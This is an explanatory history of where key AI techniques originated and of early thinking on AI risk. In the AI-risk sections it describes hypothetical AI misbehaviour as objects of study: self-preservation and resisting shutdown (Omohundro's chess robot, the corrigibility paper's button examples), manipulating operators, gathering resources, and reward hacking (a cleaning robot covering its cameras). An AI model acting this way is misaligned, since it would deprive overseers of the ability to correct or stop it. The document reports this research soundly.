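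The team also replaced the small scoring network. The transformer multiplies each word's vector by learned weights to produce three vectors called a query, a key and a value. A word's score is the dot product of the query and that word's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the square root of the number of entries. With a query of (1, 1, 1, 1) and keys of (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, the scores in the table. The weighted sum then uses the values instead of the word vectors. The full formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the number of entries in a key.

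Dot-product scoring already existed too, and GPUs compute it very quickly. The team's new step was to divide the scores, because they suspected that large scores would otherwise push almost all the weight onto one word and leave training with hardly any signal to learn from. The original transformer also runs eight sets of attention calculations, or heads, side by side, because a single head averages away too much. Self-attention on its own ignores word order, so the team added a pattern of numbers to each embedding to mark the word's position.

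Many of the techniques used alongside the attention layers came from universities. Dropout came from the University of Toronto, and Adam, a method for choosing the size of each weight adjustment, came from Amsterdam and Toronto. Researchers at Edinburgh adapted byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common fragments. Microsoft, however, developed residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that very deep networks can learn.

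The transformer scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 41.3 using about 50 times as much computation. A well-equipped university group could have afforded eight GPUs, so money alone does not explain why the transformer came from Google.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Most are power laws, error = a × m^b, where m is the quantity that grows and b is negative. If b is −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The gains are small, but a company can forecast them before it pays for a larger model.

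The idea that a model's error falls predictably as its training data grows has academic roots. In the early 1990s, theorists including Shun-ichi Amari of the University of Tokyo derived power laws for this relationship. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, cites this theory and some measurements on single applications. The Baidu team then measured the relationship for language, images and speech, and believed it was the first to do so across such a broad range.

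*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), a study mostly by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noted that Baidu's results showed a power law for data but gave no way to predict how well a particular model would do. The MIT group looked for a formula covering model size and data together.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then did this for language on a much larger scale. All ten authors were at OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan also listed an affiliation with Johns Hopkins University. They found that error followed a power law with model size, data and computation, and some trends held across more than a ten-million-fold range. The network's exact shape mattered little. They concluded that the best use of a fixed computing budget was to train a very large model on relatively little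 data and stop well before it had finished improving. In 2022 DeepMind revised this advice in favour of smaller models and more data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) treats DeepMind's result as a refinement of OpenAI's and notes that it remains unclear why the error follows a power law.

Dario Amodei, one of the OpenAI authors, had earlier worked on Baidu's speech system Deep Speech 2, and Hestness and colleagues cite its results on how errors fell with more data. Companies therefore did most of the work on scaling laws for language models, although Kaplan held a university post.

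### From TRPO to PPO

Reinforcement learning changes a system's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For a language model, each action is the next piece of text. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected, and less likely if it earned less. The hard part is deciding how much to change the policy, because the evidence comes from the old policy's behaviour. If the change is too large, that evidence no longer applies and performance can collapse.

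John Schulman worked on this problem during his PhD at Berkeley, which led to *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO. The method looks for the change with the largest expected gain, subject to a limit on how far the new probabilities may move from the old ones. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, Schulman and his colleagues began with a procedure that in theory never makes the policy worse, then approximated it to make it practical. Their analysis also brought several older methods into one framework. Sham Kakade had developed one of these, the natural policy gradient, at the Gatsby unit, where two of DeepMind's founders later met. American military research agencies, including the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, paid for part of the Berkeley work.

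TRPO's limit requires complicated calculations. In 2017 Schulman, by then at OpenAI, and four colleagues published Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which replaces the limit with a simple cut-off. If an action did well, PPO gives no further benefit in that round of training for raising its probability beyond about 1.2 times the old value, for example from 10% to above 12%. If the action did badly, there is no further benefit for lowering its probability below about 0.8 times the old value. OpenAI later used PPO to train language models against reward models.

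The principle of limiting each change came from Berkeley, and OpenAI made it simple enough for routine use. The same person led both papers, which makes this one of the clearest lineages in this history.

### FlashAttention

Attention was slow on long texts. For a text of 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, a single attention head has to compute 64 million scores. A GPU has a small, fast memory next to its processors and a larger, slower one further away. Ordinary attention programs wrote the whole table of scores to the slow memory and read it back, which could take longer than the arithmetic.

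In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which processes the text in blocks and never stores the full table. It can do this because it builds up the softmax from running totals. In the worked example, after "the" and "man", it has a total of 10.11 and an unfinished mixture of (7.39, 2.72). For "slept" it adds 1.00 to the total and (1, 1) to the mixture. Dividing the final mixture, (8.39, 3.72), by the final total, 11.11, gives (0.76, 0.33), the same as before. Companies could therefore adopt FlashAttention without changing what their models computed.

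Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google had published a related way to save memory five months before FlashAttention, so universities were not entirely first. FlashAttention's own contribution was to fit the calculation to the hardware, which made it much faster. It shows that a university group could still improve the core of a frontier model five years after the transformer, on a problem that needed more ingenuity than computing power.

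### Counting the innovations

Individual histories depend on which techniques the historian picks. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, offers a more systematic list of 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It includes only techniques that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 used or cited as the inspiration for a modification. Barnett chose these models because they were the best open models when they came out and their developers had described them in detail.

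Barnett labels each innovation as academic or industry but gives no totals. The labels add up to 7 innovations from academia (19%) and 29 from industry (81%).

| Category | Academic | Industry | Academic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 1 | 7 | RMSNorm, a way to keep numbers in a stable range |
| Data and tokenisation | 2 | 2 | Byte-pair encoding |
| Efficiency of each step | 2 | 5 | FlashAttention |
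| Scaling laws | 0 | 2 | None |
| Training across many machines | 1 | 8 | Context parallelism, which splits a long text between processors |
| Training method | 1 | 5 | AdamW, a refinement of Adam |

The academic share falls over time. Four of the ten innovations dated before 2020 are academic, compared with three of the 26 since then. The numbers are small, but the trend is consistent with the individual histories.

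Barnett has no category for joint work, which hides some university involvement. Going by the affiliations listed on the papers, at least four that he classes as industry also had university authors: LLM.int8() (University of Washington), PTD-P (Stanford), ZeRO-Offload (University of California, Merced) and DeepSeekMoE (Peking University). The paper on training with high-quality data, which he classes as academic, had co-authors at Apple. Moving these five to a mixed category gives 6 university innovations, at least 5 mixed and at most 25 from companies alone.

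The selection also favours companies. Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its model. Barnett leaves out the research that each innovation built on, so neither backpropagation nor the 2014 attention paper is on the list. PPO is missing because it belongs to a later stage of training.

The second list comes from Epoch, an independent institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) identified innovations from a survey of language models, traced each to the earliest paper that introduced it, and checked which were used in the ten largest publicly documented models. Their 26 innovations include 14 from Google, 5 from OpenAI and 3 from Meta. Counted once for each model that uses them, Google's innovations appear 55 times, OpenAI's 19 and Meta's 13.

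This list cannot show what share of techniques came from universities, because Cottier and colleagues excluded purely academic work to compare companies. Adam, for instance, appears only in the full dataset, Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023). The 26 items on the list also overlap and come from only 23 papers. The 2017 transformer paper accounts for three: the general design, its encoder-decoder form and its way of marking word positions.

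Some of the work credited to companies on the list was done jointly with universities. Epoch's database of AI models counts a project as a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). By that rule, at least two of the 26 were collaborations, though Epoch credits both to Google. One is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Its three authors were all at the University of Toronto, but it counts as Google's because Hinton, one of the three, also held a post there. The other, a way of marking the distance between words, came from a joint Carnegie Mellon and Google paper co-written by Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot.

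By contrast, OpenAI's scaling laws paper falls well short of the threshold, since only one of its ten authors had a university affiliation. It would count as joint work only if a single academic author were enough.

### Novel papers and record-setting models

Both lists include only techniques that ended up in large models. Liang and colleagues studied AI research more broadly, using hundreds of thousands of papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. They sorted the papers by whether the authors worked at universities, companies or both, and measured each paper's novelty by how unusual the combinations of works in its reference list were.

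By this measure, the median academic paper of 2020 was 2.8 times as unusual as the median company paper. But among papers published in 2015, those by all-company teams were about 74% more likely than those by all-academic teams to rank in the top tenth for citations over the next five years. Company papers also scored 42% higher on an index of disruption, which rises when later papers cite a paper but not the earlier work it built on.

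Part of the citation gap reflects who was on the teams. In a model that distinguishes only the type of team, company papers received roughly 30% more citations than academic ones over three years. (This percentage assumes the model used natural logarithms.) The gap shrinks to about 20% after adjusting for team size, the authors' seniority and citation records, the year and the subfield. Academic papers were still more novel after these adjustments. Papers by mixed teams received the most citations but were less novel than those by purely academic teams.

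Universities and companies differed most in how many record-setting models they produced. Liang and colleagues examined 173 well-known language and vision models, each the best performer of its time. Universities produced most of them in about 2012, but in 2022 companies produced 25 and universities 2. To be included, a model needed at least 1,000 citations and had to have been used in large projects, criteria that probably favour companies.

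A reference list is also an imperfect measure of originality. A paper that applies a standard network to chest X-rays can score as highly novel because it cites medicine and statistics together, while a major improvement to a familiar design may score low because it cites only familiar papers. So although the study suggests that academics explored more widely, it does not prove that they had better ideas. Liang and colleagues also point out that most company researchers first trained at universities, an influence that citation data cannot measure.

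### Was scale itself a discovery?

One can credit companies with the decisive step even if all the academic dates are right. Next-word prediction by neural network dated from 2003 and attention from 2014, but nobody knew how far performance would keep improving as the models grew. Finding out required expensive experiments that might have failed, so on this view the engineering was research too. Few universities could have run the test of PTD-P, a method of dividing one model among many processors. Its developers used hardware with more than 5,000 times the capacity of the machine behind the original transformer, based on Barnett's figures.

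Estimates of how much individual inventions contributed give this view some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that draws on a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that mixture-of-experts makes training two or three times as efficient. In this design, only part of the network runs for each token. The essay estimates that five other well-known refinements, including RMSNorm and better tokenisers, together improve efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. These are one writer's rough figures, but they suggest that a count of named techniques misses much of what made models better.

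The opposing argument is that the companies scaled up published methods. Google had published the transformer, and AlexNet had shown what a large network trained on GPUs could do. Baidu had published its scaling curves, which followed academic theory. The MIT group's work shows that university researchers could also study scaling, using smaller models.

This is a good argument for the value of open publication but a weaker one for crediting universities, since several of the public methods came from companies. Small experiments also could not establish that a curve would continue for several more orders of magnitude. It seems fair to call OpenAI's result a discovery, even though the question and the mathematics were older.

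Lack of computing power only partly explains the low academic share in Barnett's list. A group limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 processors could have developed about half of the 36 innovations. For that half, other advantages of companies probably mattered more, such as colleagues who already trained large models and knew where they failed. But the computing capacity behind a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued.

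### What the newer evidence can show

Companies produce a growing share of the best-known models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) attributes nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Over the same period, universities remained the largest source of the 100 most-cited AI papers each year. This is compatible with the finding that company papers are more likely to be heavily cited, because universities publish far more papers.

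It has become harder to tell what the models contain. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, from the 2026 edition of the same index, frontier labs no longer report even how many parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) their models have. Barnett left out closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Epoch left out GPT-4, both for lack of information, so their lists describe the most open part of the industry.

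Even published papers can leave out what made a model better. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on the essay about algorithmic progress, compares DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher with two openly documented models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher matched their score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with about a tenth of the computation, and the commenter found almost nothing in DeepMind's paper to explain this. Better data is one possible explanation. A single benchmark is thin evidence, but the example shows how a company can have a large advantage that wouldn't appear in any list of published innovations.

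A participant in the same discussion noted that the 2025 study and Epoch's both stop in mid-2023. They do not cover Muon, a training method that Keller Jordan and collaborators released on a personal website in 2024 and that Moonshot later used for its Kimi K2 model. Jordan developed it outside universities and the frontier labs.

Secrecy could distort the count in either direction, because labs may hide their own inventions or their use of a university's methods. Hidden inventions probably distort it more, since academics usually publish their methods whether or not a company uses them. If so, companies' true share of recent innovations is higher than the 81% in Barnett's list.

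## How much thinking about AI risk came before the companies' safety teams?

Researchers had worked out most of the basic arguments about dangerous AI before OpenAI began in December 2015. Academics wrote several of the main texts, starting with an MIT mathematician's 1960 article. From 2000, however, much of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was independent of any university and relied on private donors.

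### Machines that follow instructions too literally

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the common view that people can always correct a machine because they built it. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, programs that learned to play checkers were already beating the people who had written them. Wiener expected later machines to find strategies their designers had not foreseen and carry them out before anybody understood what was happening.

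People can stop a machine in time only if they know they need to. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the scoring rules for those games do not match what the country's people want, the machine may win under the rules and still destroy the country. Wiener came close to stating the modern alignment problem when he wrote that, where people cannot step in quickly enough, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

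Wiener offered no way to be sure. He also thought greater intelligence would make a machine harder to control, and compared its owner to a slaveholder who wants a slave to be both clever and obedient.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed a partial solution. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, of the University of Washington, worked on planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A planner told to free up space on a disk might delete the only copy of somebody's work, since nothing in the goal forbids it. They therefore gave the planner two kinds of standing instruction:

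- "Dont-disturb" forbids any action that makes a chosen condition false. If condition C is true in the starting state W₀, it must still be true in every later state W₁, W₂ and so on.
- "Restore" lets the planner break a condition temporarily, as long as it puts things right by the end.

A dont-disturb instruction overrides the user's orders, which in turn override a restore instruction. Suppose a dont-disturb instruction requires that every file either still exist or have a copy on backup tape. Before the planner adds "delete paper.tex" to its plan, it works out that the deletion would break this condition unless a copy exists. If there is no copy, it must copy the file to tape first or refuse to delete it.

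The check is quick, but it works only if the planner knows the complete state of the world, nothing else changes that state, and every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and ended it with a list of open questions. They did not claim to have found the right definition of harm.

Weld and Etzioni wanted to know, among other things, how their work related to software safety, an older university subject that Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, had surveyed in 1986. A program can meet its specification and still cause an accident if the specification leaves out something about the machinery or the people around it. Software safety engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause them. Weld and Etzioni cited Leveson only when raising the question of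 how the two subjects were related, so the documented link between them was thin.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1951 Alan Turing, then at the University of Manchester, raised the possibility that a machine could be cleverer than its owners, which would make one that follows instructions too literally more dangerous. He thought people might keep such machines under control by cutting the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled as a species (Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

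The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, developed the worry into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

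Good began by asserting that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he discussed at length how a brain might represent meaning. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess about the type of system that now leads the field. He was less accurate about timing, as he thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

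The argument also depends on an assumption about how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If each machine designs a successor 50% better than itself, the tenth successor is about 58 times as capable as the first machine. If the percentage improvement halves each time (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), capability stays below 2.4 times the starting level. Good's premises are not enough to tell which pattern to expect.

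### Measuring ability without measuring goals

Shane Legg quoted Good's passage in the last chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), so the link to Good is explicit. Most of the thesis is mathematics. Its best-known result is a formal definition of intelligence, which Legg had already published with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). They started from experts' informal definitions and looked for what these had in common. Legg's summary was that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

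An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and a numerical reward. A maze, a chess opponent and a stock market would all count. The definition is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. In words, the measure takes the agent's expected score in every possible environment, gives each score a weight that halves for every additional bit of complexity, and adds up the results.

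If the task of predicting identical digits took 10 bits to describe and chess took 30 (both numbers are invented), their weights would be 1/1,024 and roughly 1/1,000,000,000. A program that could only predict the digits would score about a million times as high as one that could only play chess. Legg accepted this odd result. He placed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a program that could recognise only 0000… and 1111…, because generality raises the score under his definition, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

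Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition but not a practical test. AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter had devised, achieves essentially the highest possible score but would need infinite computing power.

Legg's formula doesn't include the agent's own goals, because the reward comes from the environment. Some of the environments it sums over reward an agent for curing patients, and others reward it for poisoning them. A high score means that the agent would be good at either task, but doesn't show which it would choose without a reward. An agent that refused to poison anyone would score slightly lower. Making a system more intelligent in Legg's sense therefore doesn't by itself make it safer.

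In the closing pages of his thesis, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He argued that even a small chance of building one justified preparing early, because ethical thinking usually lags behind technology. He also wrote that the topic was almost taboo among researchers, two years before he co-founded DeepMind.

### Why a harmless goal might still be dangerous

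*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave a reason to worry about systems with apparently innocent goals. Stephen Omohundro, who ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems, explained the idea at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, using the example of a chess robot. He said the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (*AGI-08 Talk*, transcript published 2009).

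Suppose the chess robot's only goal is to win games, and it can predict the effects of its actions. It can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, because they would help it win more games, and to protect its current goal, because it would neglect chess if somebody changed that goal to checkers. None of these reasons is specific to chess. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteracted them.

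He also argued that such systems would become more consistent over time. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, spending money on each trip and getting no better off. A machine that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove preferences like these. According to a theorem from economics, an agent with fully consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising the average value of a single score, called its utility.

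Burden et al. question whether advanced AI must work this way, since people are often irrational and do not obviously maximise anything. This weakens the claim that all intelligent systems converge on one design. It is a weaker objection to the chess robot example, which requires only a system that plans towards a distant goal and understands that it cannot reach that goal once it is switched off.

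The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the drives argument under the name "instrumental convergence". He combined it with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. In his best-known example, from 2003, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Limiting the number of paperclips would not obviously help, because a system told to make exactly one million can never be completely certain of its count and may use the planet's resources to keep checking.

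Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* connected these ideas to the intelligence explosion. Bostrom argued that if a machine's abilities grow very fast, people may get only one chance to give it the right goal. If the goal is slightly wrong, the machine will have reasons to gather resources and resist correction. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, had described the danger as indifference rather than malice, because a machine may have other uses for scarce resources that people need.

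Understanding what people meant is different from caring about it, much as a tax lawyer can understand the purpose of a law and still look for the loophole. This is the usual reply to the common objection that any machine clever enough to take over the world would understand that nobody wanted it covered in paperclips. The reply is sound, but it establishes only that a machine can be intelligent without having good goals. Bostrom's arguments could not establish how often this would happen in systems trained on human language and human judgements.

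### The trouble with an off switch

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, asked how to make a utility-maximising agent "corrigible", meaning that it cooperates when its operators try to correct it or shut it down.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose an agent has a careful plan worth 10 points. If shutdown is worth 0 points, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent has a reason to frighten or trick them into pressing it.

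Burden et al. also warn that setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10, which makes the agent indifferent to it, may lead the agent to take large risks. A gamble with an even chance of 16 points or nothing is worth 8 on average, so the agent should prefer the careful plan. But if the agent can force a shutdown worth 10 whenever the gamble fails, the gamble's average value rises to (16 + 10) / 2 = 13, and the agent should take it.

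The four researchers examined several more elaborate proposals and found that none met all their requirements. Their contribution was to state the problem precisely enough for others to work on it.

### Who employed the authors, and who paid

The table sorts the texts by their authors' employers at the time of writing.

| Year | Work | Employer | Place of origin | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
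| 1960 | Wiener | MIT | University | Article in *Science* |
| 1965 | Good | Institute for Defense Analyses, then Oxford | Independent institute and university | Chapter in a book series |
| 1994 | Weld and Etzioni | University of Washington | University | Conference paper |
| 2008 | Omohundro | Self-Aware Systems | Company | Conference paper |
| 2008 | Legg | IDSIA, Lugano | University | Doctoral thesis |
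| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Oxford | University | University press book |
| 2015 | The corrigibility paper | MIRI and Oxford | Independent institute and university | Workshop paper |

Good is the hardest to tie to one institution. He had raised the subject in a 1959 lecture at IBM, where he said the outcome might be utopia or extermination. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, his article grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, and he thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

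Public money supported some of the university work. Weld and Etzioni had funding from the National Science Foundation, their own university and the Office of Naval Research, which later helped pay for TRPO at Berkeley. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for Legg's research, and he thanked it for backing a subject that many agencies would not support. After finishing the research, he won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian organisation, according to The Lecture List, a website that advertises public talks.

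Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to build a friendly, self-improving AI. It later concentrated on the dangers of AI instead. MIRI relied on individuals, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped develop Skype, as the main early funders of AI safety organisations.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology writer and entrepreneur who had endowed a new research school at the university. Under Bostrom, philosophers worked there with mathematicians and computer scientists to study several threats, including AI. The philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed the institute in April 2024. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn set up the Centre for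 the Study of Existential Risk, which studied AI along with biological and environmental threats. Timelines Wiki dates its launch to 2013.

Funding grew after a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, an independent body that Tallinn had also helped to found, invited academics, company researchers and people from MIRI and the Oxford institute. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for research. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, partly with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre under Bostrom, and MIRI received $250,000. Most of the rest went to university researchers, including Weld, who had issued his call to arms in 1994.

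### Fairness and robustness

Some university research on harmful software had no connection with superintelligence. In 1996 Batya Friedman of Colby College and Helen Nissenbaum of Princeton published a study of bias in computer systems. They distinguished between designers' existing prejudices, bias that arises from technical choices, and bias that appears only when people use a system in a setting its designers had not expected. An airline booking system that lists one company's flights first can steer customers without containing any error. By 2012 computer scientists were writing mathematical definitions of fairness, and companies took part early. *Fairness Through Awareness*, an influential paper of that year, had authors at Microsoft, IBM and the University of Toronto. It required a system to treat similar people similarly, which leaves open who counts as similar.

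Robustness research studies whether a system keeps working when conditions change or somebody tries to fool it. In 2004, a group at the University of Washington modelled spam filtering as a contest in which the sender rewrites messages to get past the filter and the filter adapts. In 2013, researchers from Google, New York University and Montréal showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify it. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, later helped found OpenAI.

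These traditions dealt with systems that people were already using, so their claims were easier to test than claims about superintelligent AI, which nobody could run experiments on in 2014. For example, a researcher can measure how often an altered picture fools a network.

### Was this work academic?

Six of the seven works in the table had at least one author who was employed by a university when the work was written or published. That count makes the subject look more academic than it was, because the table leaves out most of Yudkowsky's writing. His long essays on friendly AI appeared on the Singularity Institute's website, and from 2006 he wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, the blog that the online forum LessWrong later grew out of. Legg pointed out in 2008 that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. In the same chapter he called the institute perhaps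 the premier organisation working on the safe development of powerful AI.

Writing about AI risk outside journals meant doing without reviewers, who might have demanded clearer definitions and more attention to existing work. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, which Timelines Wiki attributes to Jonah Sinick and dates to 2013, notes how strongly Wiener's article overlaps with the forum's themes. The surprise in the post suggests that many members had reached similar conclusions without knowing that a famous MIT professor had published them in *Science* half a century earlier. The overlap shows that the ideas were similar, but a citation would be needed to show that LessWrong's came from Wiener.

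Peer review is an imperfect test of whether work is academic, though. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Legg's remarks on risk did not appear in journals either, but both men worked in universities. A university post did not guarantee respectability. Vernor Vinge was a professor at San Diego State University when he predicted in 1993 that runaway machine intelligence might end in human extinction. Burden et al. report that Rees, who later helped set up the Cambridge centre, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

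People and ideas also moved in both directions between universities and researchers outside them. In Memphis, Omohundro credited one of his exceptions to Carl Shulman, who in 2005 took part in one of Yudkowsky's experiments on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* together for a Cambridge University Press handbook. Bostrom built on Omohundro's drives, and his Oxford colleague Armstrong wrote about corrigibility with MIRI's staff.

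Universities supplied several of the founding ideas, and independent institutes kept people working on them full-time. The taboo that Legg described helps explain why. A young computer scientist who chose this subject in 2005 would have struggled to find a supervisor, a grant or a journal, whereas MIRI needed to convince only a few wealthy donors.

### Tools for engineers, or an agenda?

Almost none of this work gave engineers a method they could use on a neural network. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a complete, hand-written description of its world. Legg acknowledged that attempts to scale down the theory behind AIXI had not yet produced practical algorithms that the mainstream had adopted. The corrigibility paper analysed agents with an explicit utility function. A language model instead has billions of weights that no person wrote, so its developers cannot simply look up its goals.

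Defenders of the early work can answer that finding the right problems was the hard part, and that a research agenda can be valuable even if every solution it proposes fails. Before anyone could build a capable system, Wiener and Omohundro had identified specific ways it could go wrong. Burden et al. think the publicity around *Superintelligence* may also have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

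Early thinking about AI risk can also point researchers in the wrong direction. The theorists of the 2000s concentrated on agents with fixed, explicit goals and paid little attention to systems that learn from examples, although neural networks were already improving. The software safety and robustness researchers had more usable techniques, but few of them asked what would happen if the system were cleverer than its operators.

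One of Omohundro's examples turned out to apply quite directly to learning systems. He warned that a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its win counter may increase the number without playing. Engineers who train systems by reinforcement learning now call this kind of failure reward hacking, and the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed it among the problems to study by experiment.

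## How did safety ideas and safety researchers enter the companies?

Safety research reached the companies through joint papers and then through hiring. In 2016 researchers at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI wrote about it with people at Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and MIRI, and in the following years the companies hired many of the academics who worked on it. This move changed the research, because the companies had learning systems that researchers could test the problems on.

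### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The best known of the joint papers is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman was at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were doctoral students at Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Their main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

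| Problem | The designer's question | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Can it do the job without damaging other things? | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Does the reward measure what people actually want? | Cover its cameras, because it earns reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Will it behave well if people can check only some of its work? | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
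| Safe exploration | Can it try new methods without a disaster? | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Will it cope in a place unlike the one it trained in? | Use office cleaning methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a robot the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically check often how well the robot is meeting it. Exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even if the objective is correct.

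Side effects show why the problems are difficult. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. If the penalty covers any change to the room, the robot will try to stop people from changing it. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. A penalty on the robot's power to affect its surroundings has other flaws. One standard measure of that power counts a button that cuts electricity to a million homes as only a single yes-or-no choice. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash the vase now to remove its option of smashing it later.

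Most of the worries in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were older than the paper. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner needed a list of conditions to protect, and Amodei and colleagues, who cited that work, asked whether a robot could manage without such a list. Omohundro had already imagined a chess robot that cheated, which is an example of what the paper calls reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues also cited Bostrom and research from Oxford and MIRI, but they described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Informal essays by Steinhardt and Christiano, the paper's two university authors, had helped inspire it, so the two contributed more than their number suggests.

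The paper mainly added experiments that people could run on existing systems. To study side effects, a researcher could put a learning agent in a simple simulated world, reward it only for moving a block, and see whether it learned to avoid the vases in its way. To study distributional shift, a researcher could train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then test it on noisy or accented speech. The aim was for the recogniser's confidence to fall as it made more mistakes.

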